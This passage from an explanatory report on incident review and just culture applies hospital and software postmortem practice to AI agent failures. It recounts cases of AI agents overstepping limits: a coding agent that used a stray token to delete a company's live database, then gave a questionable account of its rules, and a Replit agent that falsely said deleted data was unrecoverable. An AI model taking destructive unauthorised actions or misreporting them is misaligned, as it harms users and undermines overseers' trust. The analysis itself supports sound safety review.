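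Defenders of flowcharts can reply that someone will decide whether a person is at fault even without one, and that written questions at least let other people challenge the decision. Sharing the decision also limits one person's power, which is why American Airlines required a union coordinator to approve any finding of recklessness. This helps only if the second person can refuse without fear. The 2025 NHS tool requires two people, but both work for the employer.

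Another objection is that these procedures assess individuals even though most causes lie in the system. Once a manager opens a file with an employee's name on it, the obvious way to close it is to reach a finding about that employee. NHS England tries to prevent this by requiring a system review first, but it relies on managers to wait for one. The refund company could refuse to open a file on an individual until the investigator has written down the system factors and someone has started to fix them.

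Staff may also see bias in who faces the process. *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, MiP's interview with the trust's workforce director, reports that a disproportionate number of the trust's disciplinary cases involve ethnic minority staff. NHS England says its 2018 guide helps reduce unconscious bias, and the 2025 tool includes a question about differences in training and culture. These measures are sensible, but neither document gives figures to show that they work. A company can track how often each group of staff enters the process and what happens to them. Hiding names from the people who judge a case may also help.

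Finally, people who were harmed may want someone held responsible. Joanne Hughes, a patient and public representative quoted by NHS England, says families often ask who was responsible when they really want to know "what happened and why". A customer who is missing $400 probably cares more about getting the money back than about what happens to the approver. That won't be true of everyone. If the agent had exposed a customer's address to a violent former partner, telling the customer that the company had learned a lot would not be enough. A just culture still allows discipline for gross negligence and deliberate harm.

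### Restorative practice at Mersey Care

In Dekker's alternative, the people affected begin by trying to work out together who was harmed, what would help them, and who should provide that help. An employee who made a mistake can be one of those harmed. Accountability means explaining what happened and helping to put it right.

Mersey Care, a community and mental health trust in the Liverpool region with about 8,000 staff, adopted this approach after its attempts to make discipline faster and better did not bring the improvement it wanted. Over 18 months, it replaced many investigations of individuals with conversations among everyone involved. It stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, removed judgmental language from its policies and shared facts earlier to stop rumors. It also trained volunteers to promote the approach, expanded counseling and reviewed incidents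 within 72 hours instead of five working days.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two units | 66 | 37 |
| Requests for face-to-face counseling per year | 283 | 378 |
| Average salary costs per year, adjusted | £157 million | £148 million |

Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year between 2014 and 2017. Kaur and colleagues assume that the number of events stayed about the same, and attribute the increase to openness. But that period starts before the new approach, so part of the increase may have had other causes. The fall in cases is also partly automatic, since a trust that stops suspending people will have fewer suspensions. The fall does show that managers followed the new policy, which Edwards could not show for most hospitals.

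Kaur and colleagues estimate a benefit of about £2.5 million a year, but this is mostly an assumption. They found £5 million in savings and credited half to the new approach, without a comparison group to justify that share. They put the salary saving at £4 million a year, although their own averages differ by about £9 million. By the second year, adjusted salary costs had risen from £143 million back to £154 million.

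Two of the study's five authors were executives at the trust, and the researchers interviewed mainly senior staff, so the reported improvements in trust and morale largely reflect the views of the people in charge. The trust's own figures, published by NHS England (2019), show disciplinary investigations falling by 54% in two years while its workforce more than doubled. Neither the study nor these figures measured whether patients suffered less harm.

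The refund company could try the approach on the chatbot case without giving up much. The customer needs a clear answer about the promised replacement, and the company should probably honor the promise. The colleague who dealt with the angry customer may need an apology. The employee has to explain what they did and why they hid it, and the manager has to find out why the approved tool didn't meet the employee's needs. If the employee lies again in that conversation, the company can still take disciplinary action.

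## Reviewing a case in a meeting

NHS England wants managers to review the system before they judge anyone's conduct. Hospitals hold such reviews in morbidity and mortality conferences, and software companies hold them in blameless postmortems. A company can borrow from both to review an AI agent's error, but it will also need to rerun the failed case many times.

### A well-run hospital conference

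The conference is partly a lesson and partly a repair shop. Liu (2005) sees it as a setting where doctors in training can learn to talk about errors while the hospital improves its care. Suppose a patient develops a blood clot after a hip operation because nobody ordered the drug that prevents clots. A good conference might handle the case like this:

1. The organizer chooses the case because it could easily happen to another patient, even if other cases that month were more dramatic.
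2. A doctor who didn't treat the patient reads the chart and talks privately with everyone involved, so that nobody hears a criticism for the first time in front of colleagues.
3. The presenter gives a neutral timeline. "No order for a blood thinner by 6 p.m." is neutral, while "the resident forgot the blood thinner" has already settled the cause.
4. The group discusses why it happened. Perhaps the resident thought the anesthesiologist would order the drug, and the ordering software gave no reminder. Junior staff speak first, since one firm opinion from a senior surgeon can end the discussion.
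5. The group agrees on actions, each with one owner and a date. Here, the software could refuse to complete a hip patient's orders until someone has made a decision about blood thinners.
6. The next conference starts with those actions. The owner reports whether the software has changed and how many hip patients have received the drug since.

The first step, choosing cases, is harder than it looks because an error may not come up until it harms someone. Bernstein (2016), an orthopedic surgeon, points out that a surgeon who fails to give hip patients the drug that prevents clots could repeat the error many times before a patient has a clot and the case reaches the conference. A conference that also looked at a few randomly chosen hip patients might find the error earlier. For the same reason, the refund company can choose its cases from staff reports, triggers and the monthly log sample.

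### Google's written review

A postmortem starts with a document. Google compares a good and a bad example written about the same outage. The good one had a single owner and went out less than a week after the incident closed. Each action in it had an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines disappears. The bad one had four owners and contained promises to "improve" things. It came out four months late, after the outage had happened again.

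Each format lacks something that the other has. A conference reaches only the people in the room unless someone writes it up, and its actions are easy to forget without a tracking system. Even an excellent postmortem may go unread. Google tries to prevent this with reading clubs and meetings where one team presents an incident and other teams ask questions. It also rewards engineers for completing the actions, because rewarding only the writing would leave many repairs unfinished.

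A postmortem is also a poor place to discuss an individual's skill. Surgeons have traditionally done this at their conferences, but Russell (2021), in *Improving surgery*, notes that his department's conference now puts less emphasis on individual performance, and he thinks this has rightly drawn attention to flaws in the system. A surgeon with poor technique still needs to hear about it, and so does an approver who keeps misreading the same screen. At a company, a private conversation is the better place for that.

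The refund company could write a two-page postmortem, discuss it for half an hour with approvers and engineers, and then share it with every team that uses an agent.

### How often conferences miss or avoid errors

Doctors don't always use the conference to discuss errors. For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues sent trained physicians to observe 332 case presentations at four American teaching hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001.

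| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases observed | 100 | 232 |
| Average length of a case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases that included an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Those errors that the group discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Those errors that the group traced to a cause | 38% | 79% |

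Internal medicine conferences spent three times as long on each case as surgery conferences did, but invited speakers took up 43% of the time. This left the audience only about five minutes for discussion, slightly more than the four or so in surgery. In both specialties, conference leaders seldom said plainly that they were discussing an error or admitted to one of their own. Junior doctors who never hear a senior colleague admit an error may well conclude that doing so is unwise.

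The observations are 25 years old. By 2003, according to a response quoted by UCSF (2003), the same conferences had already made many of the changes the researchers wanted, but the response included no new figures.

Other cases never reach the conference. *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths* (Hutter, Rowell and colleagues, 2006) compared one hospital's weekly surgical conference with a national quality program in which a trained nurse reviews a sample of operations. According to The Hospitalist, the nurse found 28 deaths and complications in 29% of 1,439 operations, while the conferences had covered 14 of the deaths and complications in 6% of the operations.

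A weekly meeting could hardly discuss all 400 or so complications that the nurse found, many of them probably minor infections. Leaving most of them out does no harm if someone counts them elsewhere, but it becomes a problem when surgeons treat the conference's list as their complication rate. In this hospital, that would have understated the rate almost fivefold. The missing deaths are harder to excuse. Hutter and colleagues responded with a web-based system for recording complications in a standard way.

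### Better discussion and better outcomes

A hospital can fix all of these problems and still not know whether its patients are safer. Pierluissi's team measured what people said, and Hutter's team measured which cases came up. A more structured conference could improve both measures without preventing any clots, and the review mentioned earlier found no definitive evidence that conferences achieve their aims.

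*National Surgical Quality Improvement Program integration with Morbidity and Mortality conference* (2016) describes how one hospital linked its conference to the same national program and tracked an outcome, its rate of adverse events, over two years. The title calls this link "essential to success", but a before-and-after comparison in one hospital can't establish that, because staffing, the mix of patients or the way nurses recorded complications could also have changed in those years.

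The case for these meetings therefore rests mainly on the common-sense idea that people who understand why something failed are more likely to fix it. A company can test this on its own errors more easily than a hospital can. If a meeting leads to a change in how the refund agent handles split deliveries, the company can count double shipping refunds for two months before and after the change, and compare them with a kind of error it did nothing about.

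### Preparing an AI agent's case

When the refund company picks a case, someone should first save everything needed to run it again: the run log, the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the policy in force when the case was first run. Suppliers update and retire their models, so the company should ask its supplier at once which version ran and how long it will remain available.

The organizer then writes the timeline from the run log. An agent's own explanation is weak evidence, so the file should include it only as another of the agent's outputs. Beside each step, the timeline should show what the agent could see at that moment. In the decimal-point case, the agent could see an order total of "400.0", but not that the tool's format had changed at 8:00 that morning. An engineer reading the log afterwards knows about the change and may unconsciously blame the agent for missing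 it.

The supplier should attend the meeting, or at least answer written questions before it. It may know of other customers who have had the same failure, and it can examine things the company can't, such as changes to the model. The supplier has a reason to blame the company's setup, and the company has a reason to blame the model, so it helps if they go through the same log together.

Once the group agrees on the timeline, it can use the categories on the report form to look for causes. It should spend most of its time on why the permissions and checks allowed the result, because the company has much more control over those than over the model's mistakes. A language model will sometimes misread a number, and a company that rents the model can do little to prevent that.

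### Replaying the failure

A single replay proves little about an AI agent that fails only some of the time, although engineers usually investigate a crash by running the program again. If the agent fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* replays all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 10%, ten replays all succeed 35% of the time.

| Share of runs that fail | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
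|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |

The last row is close to the decimal-point case, where four of about 900 refunds went wrong. Refund runs are short, so a few hundred replays are practical. They may not be practical for a coding agent that works on one task all day.

Replays are most useful for comparing two versions of a case that differ in one respect. Suppose engineers replay a split delivery 100 times with the old policy wording and get 11 double refunds, then 100 times with the new wording and get one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such tests, so the wording is very probably a cause.

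Engineers can also start the replay partway through. If the agent fails in 10% of runs from the beginning, but in 90% of runs that start just after it wrote "shipping not yet refunded" in its notes, it most likely made the mistake in that note or earlier. The group can then focus on what the agent had read before it wrote the note.

All of this has to happen in a test copy that can't pay customers or delete anything. Engineers usually feed the agent the tool replies from the original run, but if the agent takes a new path, it will need replies that the log doesn't contain. The test copy then needs working tools of its own, and the results may differ if those tools differ from the real ones. A hundred successful replays don't prove that a fault is gone, because the failure rate could still be about 3%, or 60 of the 2,000 split deliveries in a month.

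### Why "fix the prompt" is a weak action

At the end of a long meeting, it is tempting to agree that everyone will be more careful. Workplace safety specialists rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people doing the right thing every time, with training and warnings near the bottom and removal of the hazard at the top. The same ranking works for the refund agent that paid $40 on a $4 order:

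| Strength | Action | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Remind approvers to check the order | They are busy, and small refunds never reach them |
| Weak | Tell the agent never to refund more than the customer paid | The agent misreads what the customer paid |
| Moderate | Have a second person approve refunds | Both people trust the same wrong summary |
| Strong | Have the payment system reject any refund larger than the order | A refund can be wrong and still smaller than the order |
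| Strongest | Let the agent choose which items to refund, while the payment system looks up the prices | The agent chooses the wrong items |

Google criticizes its own bad postmortem for proposing an action that amounts to making people less error-prone, because changing automated systems is generally more reliable than changing people's behavior. It quotes the engineer Dan Milstein: "Let’s plan for a future where we’re all as stupid as we are today."

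An instruction in a prompt works much like a warning to staff, even though it is part of the software, because the agent reads it and usually follows it. A commenter quoted in ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* treats prompting as equivalent to written procedures. A new instruction may also change how the agent handles other cases, and it takes many replays to tell whether it worked. By contrast, an engineer can test a payment limit with a handful of refunds, because ordinary code gives the same answer each time.

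Changing the prompt is often still worthwhile. It takes minutes, and clearer wording is the natural fix when unclear wording caused the error. If new wording cut the double shipping refunds from 200 a month to 20, the company should use it right away, but keep the case open until the payment system blocks second refunds of the same shipping fee.

### A coding agent deletes a company's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway's servers. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The following table lists the steps Crane describes and what a review would need to find out about each.

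| What happened | What reviewers should look for in the log |
|---|---|
| The agent met a login problem while working in staging, a test environment | Its task, and any rule about deleting things |
| It found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file | Any sign of what the token was for and what it could do |
| It used the token to order the deletion of a storage volume | Any sign that live data was on that volume |
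| Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation | The exact command and reply |

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete databases. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

Much of the publicity was about the agent's "confession". Asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent admitting that it ignored its safety rules. But the rule it quoted forbids destructive "git commands", which change the stored history of a program's code, and the deletion was not a git command. ServiceNow, whose writer went through the rules file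 with Crane, describes a more general ban on destructive commands. A reviewer would have to read the file to see whether the agent broke a clear rule or afterwards reinterpreted a narrower one to cover the deletion.

Relying on the agent after a failure can also slow recovery. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's database and told him he couldn't restore it. According to Fortune (2025), he then recovered the data himself.

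### Railway's reply

Railway responded a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab, one of its engineers. The two companies agree on the command and the token but describe the rest differently.

| | Crane, the day after | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through the API, the interface for programs; users of the website had 48 hours to undo it |
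| Token | Every token has full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice clear |
| Backups | Stored on the same volume and lost with it | The deletion made them look unavailable; Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |
| Data | Three months of bookings gone | All restored |

Crane was wrong that the data was permanently lost, but he had little way of knowing, because for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The long wait deserves separate discussion in a review, because a backup is much less useful if the support staff don't know it exists.

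Railway changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

Several news reports confused the companies involved. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, on the technology site Tech.co, that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic". Anthropic supplied the model, but Anysphere made Cursor, as Dina (2026) reported in June in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, according to Cursor (2026). ABC News described Cursor as Railway's product. Anyone who relied on either report would send questions to the wrong supplier. A review should therefore begin by listing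 who made the model, who made the agent and who ran the systems it could reach.

### The same deletion under two kinds of review

Reviewers who set out to assign blame in this case would quickly conclude that a rogue agent ignored its instructions, or that Crane carelessly left a powerful token in a file. Either conclusion would lead to weak actions, such as a sterner prompt or a reminder to developers about passwords. Some of the public replies assigned blame in this way, and Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" in his statement to ABC News, although he also described the missing delay in Railway's own system.

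A system review would ask why one command could do so much damage, whoever sent it, and an earlier incident is good evidence that this is the better question. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command and losing live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer called the deletion their own mistake and didn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were permanent and bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. Railway's forum later marked the thread "solved" because nobody had posted in it for a while.

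Railway had therefore received a clear report of the hazard before the agent encountered it. Cooper says the company was already working on improvements, so it may have heeded the report, but the command had not changed by April 24. Reviewers should also ask whether Railway could have restored the first customer's data from the copies it keeps elsewhere.

| | Blaming review | System review |
|---|---|---|
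| Main question | Who deleted the database? | Why could one command delete it? |
| PocketOS | Warn developers about tokens | Keep live passwords where agents can't reach them, and store a recent backup with another company |
| Cursor | Write a firmer instruction | Have ordinary code stop destructive commands until a person approves them |
| Railway | Remind customers to choose the right token | Delay every deletion and limit what each token can do |
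| Next meeting | Ask whether everyone has read the warning | Send the same command in a test copy and see what stops it |

Railway's 48-hour delay is a strong action because it protects customers from agents, people and faulty scripts. But Railway went too far in writing that "this issue can't happen moving forward", because an agent with the right password could still log in to a database and empty it without deleting the volume.

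The model is still at fault for guessing when it could have asked, even if the system review finds other causes. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, writes that the model "didn't fail" and that everything around it did, but the model's maker should still want to know how often it guesses like this. Replays with a fake delete command would show how often, and could also show whether a clearer error message or a visible label on the live volume makes the guess less common.

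The public accounts also show why one party shouldn't review such a case alone. Crane's post lists many changes for Cursor and Railway to make but hardly any for PocketOS, although its most recent usable backup appeared to be three months old. Railway's post describes the token as the customer's and the agent's behavior as typical of agents. Each company could see the other's mistakes more clearly than its own, and a joint meeting would have put all of them on one list. Crane later showed ServiceNow's writer what he had changed. A good test for any such repair, suggested by ServiceNow, is to show a month later that the same behavior would now be blocked.

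### Did Amazon add senior reviews after its March outages?

Many people cite Amazon's response to the March 2026 outages of its shopping site as an example of putting humans back in control of AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for instance, states that the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

The claim comes from a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell told staff in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Citing CNBC, Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Treadwell wrote of introducing "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

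Amazon denies that it added such a rule. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, and it publicly called reports of new approval requirements "false". The note may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped, or Treadwell may have worded it loosely. Public evidence doesn't settle whether Amazon required the reviews, so they can't be cited as something it is known to have done. Amazon did confirm a peer review that followed the December outage at its cloud business. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a further temporary program.

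In the one March incident that Amazon connects with an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says none of the incidents involved code written by AI. The distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that draws on bad documents matters for choosing a repair, even though Last Week in AWS, an industry newsletter, mocks it. A reviewer who looked only for faulty AI code would have missed this error. But the tool is still relevant, although Amazon implies otherwise by calling the cause "unrelated to AI".

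Senior approval would have been a moderate action at best. A senior engineer might have known the wiki page was out of date, or might have consulted the same page. The engineer making the change might also not have considered it AI-assisted, having only asked a tool for advice. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted work gives people a reason not to label their work that way, which would make AI errors harder to count.

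Reviewers' time is limited too. Suppose 100 engineers each make 20 AI-assisted changes a week, and 20 senior engineers share the reviews. At 15 minutes a change, each senior engineer would spend 25 hours a week on reviews. They would soon start to skim, like the refund approver with 300 cases in a shift, and the problem would grow as agents wrote more code.

Amazon's explanation suggests stronger repairs. The company could remove outdated wiki pages or stop its tools from reading them, and release each change to a small share of servers first so that a mistake affects only those servers. Amazon says it has "addressed the issue" and updated its internal guidance. Guidance alone is one of the weaker actions, and the company hasn't said publicly what else it changed.

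A company that chooses senior reviews can test them with planted faults, much as the refund company tests its approvers. If the reviewers miss most of the faults, the people at the next meeting should look for a safeguard that doesn't depend on a tired expert.

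## Sorting, counting and acting on many reports

A review meeting can handle only a few cases a month, but a reporting system that people trust will bring in far more. Robert Wachter, the interviewer in PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011), says his hospital receives 15,000 incident reports a year. A post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog estimates that writing, reading and following up reports costs one hospital $1.6 million a year in staff time. Its national figures work out to 80 minutes per report, and its author thinks most of that work yields little insight. Pham, Girard and Pronovost, in *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, also say that these systems generate too many reports, and suggest judging a system by the changes it leads to.

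Suppose the refund company's promise to its staff works, and reports rise from 60 a month to 186. The company might reduce them to a manageable number like this:

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Staff file reports | 186 reports |
| Software merges reports about the same run | 180 errors |
| An investigator links errors that one correction would have prevented | 45 faults |
| The investigator sets aside faults that someone is already fixing | 20 new faults |
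| The team chooses cases for full review | 3 faults |

The other 17 new faults still need a decision, but most need only a quick repair or a short explanation of why the company won't fix them.

Strict duplicates are usually few. In *Voluntary Neonatal Medication Incident Reporting*, a study at one hospital, researchers removed 21 duplicates from 3,070 reports. Grouping errors by the fault that caused them shortens the list much more, but it takes judgment. Two doubled shipping refunds can look identical even though unclear policy wording caused one and a payment tool that ran twice caused the other. If the investigator mistakenly links both to the wording, the company will fix the wording and believe it has solved both. Each error should keep its own record so that someone can separate them later.

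### Rating severity and likelihood

The person who files a report shouldn't have the final say on how serious it is. At Ninewells Hospital in Scotland, staff gave 81 of 3,142 surgical reports the highest severity rating. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* found that 19 of the 81 didn't meet the hospital's own criteria for that rating, and that 31 lacked vital information. These figures cover only the top-rated reports, so they don't show how many serious incidents staff rated too low. A company should have a second person rate each new fault, and recheck a few of those rated minor.

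The rating should reflect the harm a fault could plausibly do next time. In the decimal-point case, the refund that the approver reported cost nothing, while the double shipping refunds cost $1,200 a month. But the investigator found that the decimal-point fault had also caused 3 wrong payments in about 900 refunds, with an average loss of $57. At that rate, a month of 40,000 cases would produce about 133 wrong payments and about $7,600 in losses, plus any large refunds that tired approvers let through. The near miss should therefore rank above the double shipping refunds.

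Many organizations score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A wrong greeting in every message then gets the same score (1 × 5) as a rare error that reveals a customer's address to a stalker (5 × 1). If a fault could do severe harm, it is safer to have someone look at it the day it is reported, however rare it seems.

### Sorting by cause and by harm

Sidhu and colleagues found that some schemes classify AI incidents by cause and others by harm. They think an organization can use several schemes at once, because each serves a different purpose. At the refund company, the type of harm (lost money, leaked data, a false promise) helps staff decide how urgent a fault is. The type of cause (policy wording, a tool, the model, permissions) helps them decide who should fix it.

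Incident categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". The company should read every report in its "other" category each month. When it adds a category, it should record the date, so that nobody later mistakes the new label for a new problem.

Classifying reports can also become a substitute for fixing the problems they describe. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, a journal editorial, quotes Billings, a pioneer of the aviation reporting system, as warning that too many people expected solutions to come just from collecting incident reports.

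### Choosing a few cases for full review

Shojania thinks the harm an incident caused has little to do with how much a hospital can learn from it. Hospitals have ethical and political reasons to investigate whenever a patient is hurt, but he notes that a "critical incident" originally meant one that could teach something about the system. He also doubts that a whole hospital can take on even 40 major repairs a year, or about three a month. A company that investigates 20 faults a month will probably produce many recommendations that nobody carries out.

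The refund company could choose faults that got past several safeguards or whose cause nobody understands. It should choose quickly. Shojania recommends that someone knowledgeable look at reports within 24 to 48 hours, because after a few months the people involved have forgotten what happened.

Common, well-understood errors seldom deserve a full review. Shojania gives the example of falls, which are often the most frequently reported incident in a hospital. He would record a few known risk factors for each fall and look for patterns. Healthcare IT News' *Another Look* proposes collecting reports of common errors only in set months, such as medication errors in January and falls in February, and estimates that this would cut the number of reports by at least half. This is riskier for AI agents, because an update can introduce a new fault in any month. The company can instead have software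 count the familiar errors in every run log and ask staff to concentrate on the rest.

Organizations can also concentrate on one problem at a time. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which a nursing unit chooses one type of medication error and reports it for three months. Investigators then interview the nurses, plan a change with the unit's leaders and tell the nurses what they found. The program also trains nurses to describe the conditions behind an error, because earlier studies found usable information about causes in only 32% to 65% of reports. In early tests, nurses were able to carry out the program and liked it. A randomized trial in 20 units is meant to show whether it works.

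### Who decides on the fix

Hewitt and colleagues interviewed 85 people in two parts of a Canadian hospital that used the same reporting software in different ways. In general internal medicine, a nurse leader usually read each report alone and then talked to the nurse involved, while physicians reviewed the same reports separately. In obstetrics and neonatology, four people with different jobs reviewed the reports together every month and passed problems with wider causes to a departmental committee.

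The newborn unit also learned from its reports that breathing tubes were coming out by accident too often. Each employee saw this so rarely that it looked like bad luck, and the pattern became visible only when someone put the reports together. A respiratory therapist then led a prevention project with help from the hospital's quality department, which is separate from the departmental committee. At the time of the interview, the unit had gone 135 days without an accidental removal, just past its previous record of 133. That doesn't prove the project worked, and the interviews don't show that the monthly review led to the discovery. But a manager who treats each report as one nurse's mistake is unlikely to find a pattern like this.

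At the refund company, an approver, an engineer and the safety officer could meet for half an hour a week. They should search the old faults for similar ones before giving each new fault an owner, a deadline and a test of the repair, as in a good postmortem. Shojania's team interviewed staff at 30 to 40 Canadian hospitals and found that most hospitals had no good way to learn across their investigations. Noticing that the same thing had happened two years earlier often depended on one person's memory.

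### Telling reporters what happened

"We hit a send button and I never hear about it again," a nurse in internal medicine told Hewitt's team. The obstetrics division published a newsletter about its reports, but staff there still wanted to hear about their own. According to Shojania, US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals are good at following up with staff who report incidents. They thank the person who reported the incident, then ask for their comments on the analysis of its causes.

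The refund company could reply to the approver who reported the $4,000 refund like this:

> Thank you. The order tool changed its number format that morning, and the agent misread the new format. Three customers had already received too much. Since Tuesday afternoon the payment system has rejected any refund larger than the order. Have you seen anything this wouldn't catch?

The final question is useful because the approver may know of a related problem that the engineers don't. Replying to reports isn't enough, though. Shojania warns that a hospital can easily get more reports for a while, but staff become demoralized and stop reporting if it doesn't fix the problems.

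### Why report counts are not error rates

Suppose the company compares the month before its no-blame policy with a month after it, using random samples of run logs to estimate the total number of errors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported by staff | 60 | 180 |
| Estimated errors | 800 | 600 |
| Capture rate | 7.5% | 30% |
| Errors that staff did not report | 740 | 420 |

The estimated number of errors fell by a quarter, and the share of them that staff reported quadrupled. A manager who saw only the first row would conclude that errors had tripled, and might cancel the policy that led staff to report more of them.

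The company can be more confident that the capture rate rose than that errors fell. If the later estimate also comes from 400 logs, it rests on six errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 280 to 1,290 errors in the month. The earlier interval was 410 to 1,560, so errors may not have fallen. The capture rate has risen from between 4% and 15% to between 14% and 65%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall from 800 errors to 600, reviewers would need to read about 11,000 logs from each month, or roughly 900 hours of work a month. Testing a single repair takes much less work, because software can search all 40,000 logs for the error the repair was meant to stop.

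Real hospitals show the same gap between reports and errors. Macquarie University's *Study: medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* summarizes a 2015 comparison of two Australian hospitals. Researchers found errors such as a wrong dose in 27.4% of drug administrations, and potentially harmful ones in 10.2%. Staff had reported none of them. The number of reported incidents was unrelated to the actual error rate.

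### Do safer hospitals report more?

England collects incident reports from all its public hospitals, so researchers can compare reporting rates with other measures of safety. In *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (2009), Hutchinson, Young and colleagues studied 18 months of reports from acute hospitals. Reporting rose steadily after a hospital joined the national system. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in a staff survey and received better risk management ratings from the body that handles legal claims. Falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests their staff reported a wider range of problems.

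The link with culture is partly circular because some of the survey results were about incident reporting itself. Reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates.

In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), Howell, Burns and colleagues repeated the test when reporting was much more common. They had 5.9 million reports from a decade and compared hospitals in detail for 2011. The table gives rank correlations with the overall reporting rate, where 0 means no relationship.

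| Compared with the reporting rate | Correlation | Likely to be more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 | No |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 | No |
| Legal claims | −0.16 | No |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 | No |
| Staff say the hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff say they hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 | Yes |
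| Staff say the hospital punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |

The reporting rate was therefore related to how hospitals treated reports, but had no clear relationship with how patients fared. Even the clear relationships were weak, and the strongest accounted for only about 7% of the differences in hospitals' ranks. A survey also can't show whether encouragement causes people to report.

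Howell and colleagues found a correlation of −0.16 between hospitals' numbers of reports and legal claims, which chance could easily explain, so their figures don't support their summary's statement that hospitals with more reports had fewer claims. Reports of harm, counted separately, did rise with the number of claims. These reports may reflect real harm, or, as the researchers suggest, staff may take more care to report an injury when they expect a lawsuit.

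A hospital's overall death rate is also a crude measure of error, because most errors don't kill anyone and most deaths have other causes. The lack of a link doesn't show that reporting is useless, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. A company should be just as wary of ranking its teams by the number of errors they report.

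### Targets for fewer reports, or for more

If managers set a target of a third fewer reports, staff can meet it by reporting fewer errors without preventing any. If reports fall from 180 to 120 while the agent still makes 600 errors, the target is met, but the capture rate drops from 30% to 20% and the company knows less about its agent.

A rise in reports often reflects trust, but if a company sets a target for more reports, the easiest way for staff to meet it is to report trivial errors. Suppose staff add 60 reports of messages with a wrong name. Reports rise to 240 and the capture rate to 40%, although the company has learned almost nothing. An article on PSNet makes a similar point about hospitals. They already receive thousands of reports a year, many about similar events, and handling several times as many would take much more staff time and add little information.

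The capture rate is therefore not a good target either, unless the company calculates it separately for errors that cost money or could have. The company should not tie anyone's bonus to either number.

### Letting a language model sort the reports

*Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) tested how well o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, could tell whether incident reports from a Swedish region described medication errors. Two pharmacists classified the same 200 reports, and the model agreed with them on 192 (96%). When it also had to choose the type of medication error, such as prescribing or dispensing, it agreed on 153 (76.5%).

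Some of the eight disagreements were clear errors, such as when the model mistook the name of a sales catalog for a drug. In the other disagreements, the model followed the written rules while the pharmacists considered the wider context, or the report was ambiguous.

The 96% could be misleading if a hospital used the model on all its reports. The region records about 13,000 incidents a year, of which around 700 are medication errors. In five of the 200 test cases, the model labeled a report as a medication error when the pharmacists didn't. If it did the same with 2.5% of the other 12,300 reports, it would add about 300 false medication errors to the 700 real ones. That is acceptable if a pharmacist then reads the labeled reports, but it would badly inflate a chart of medication errors.

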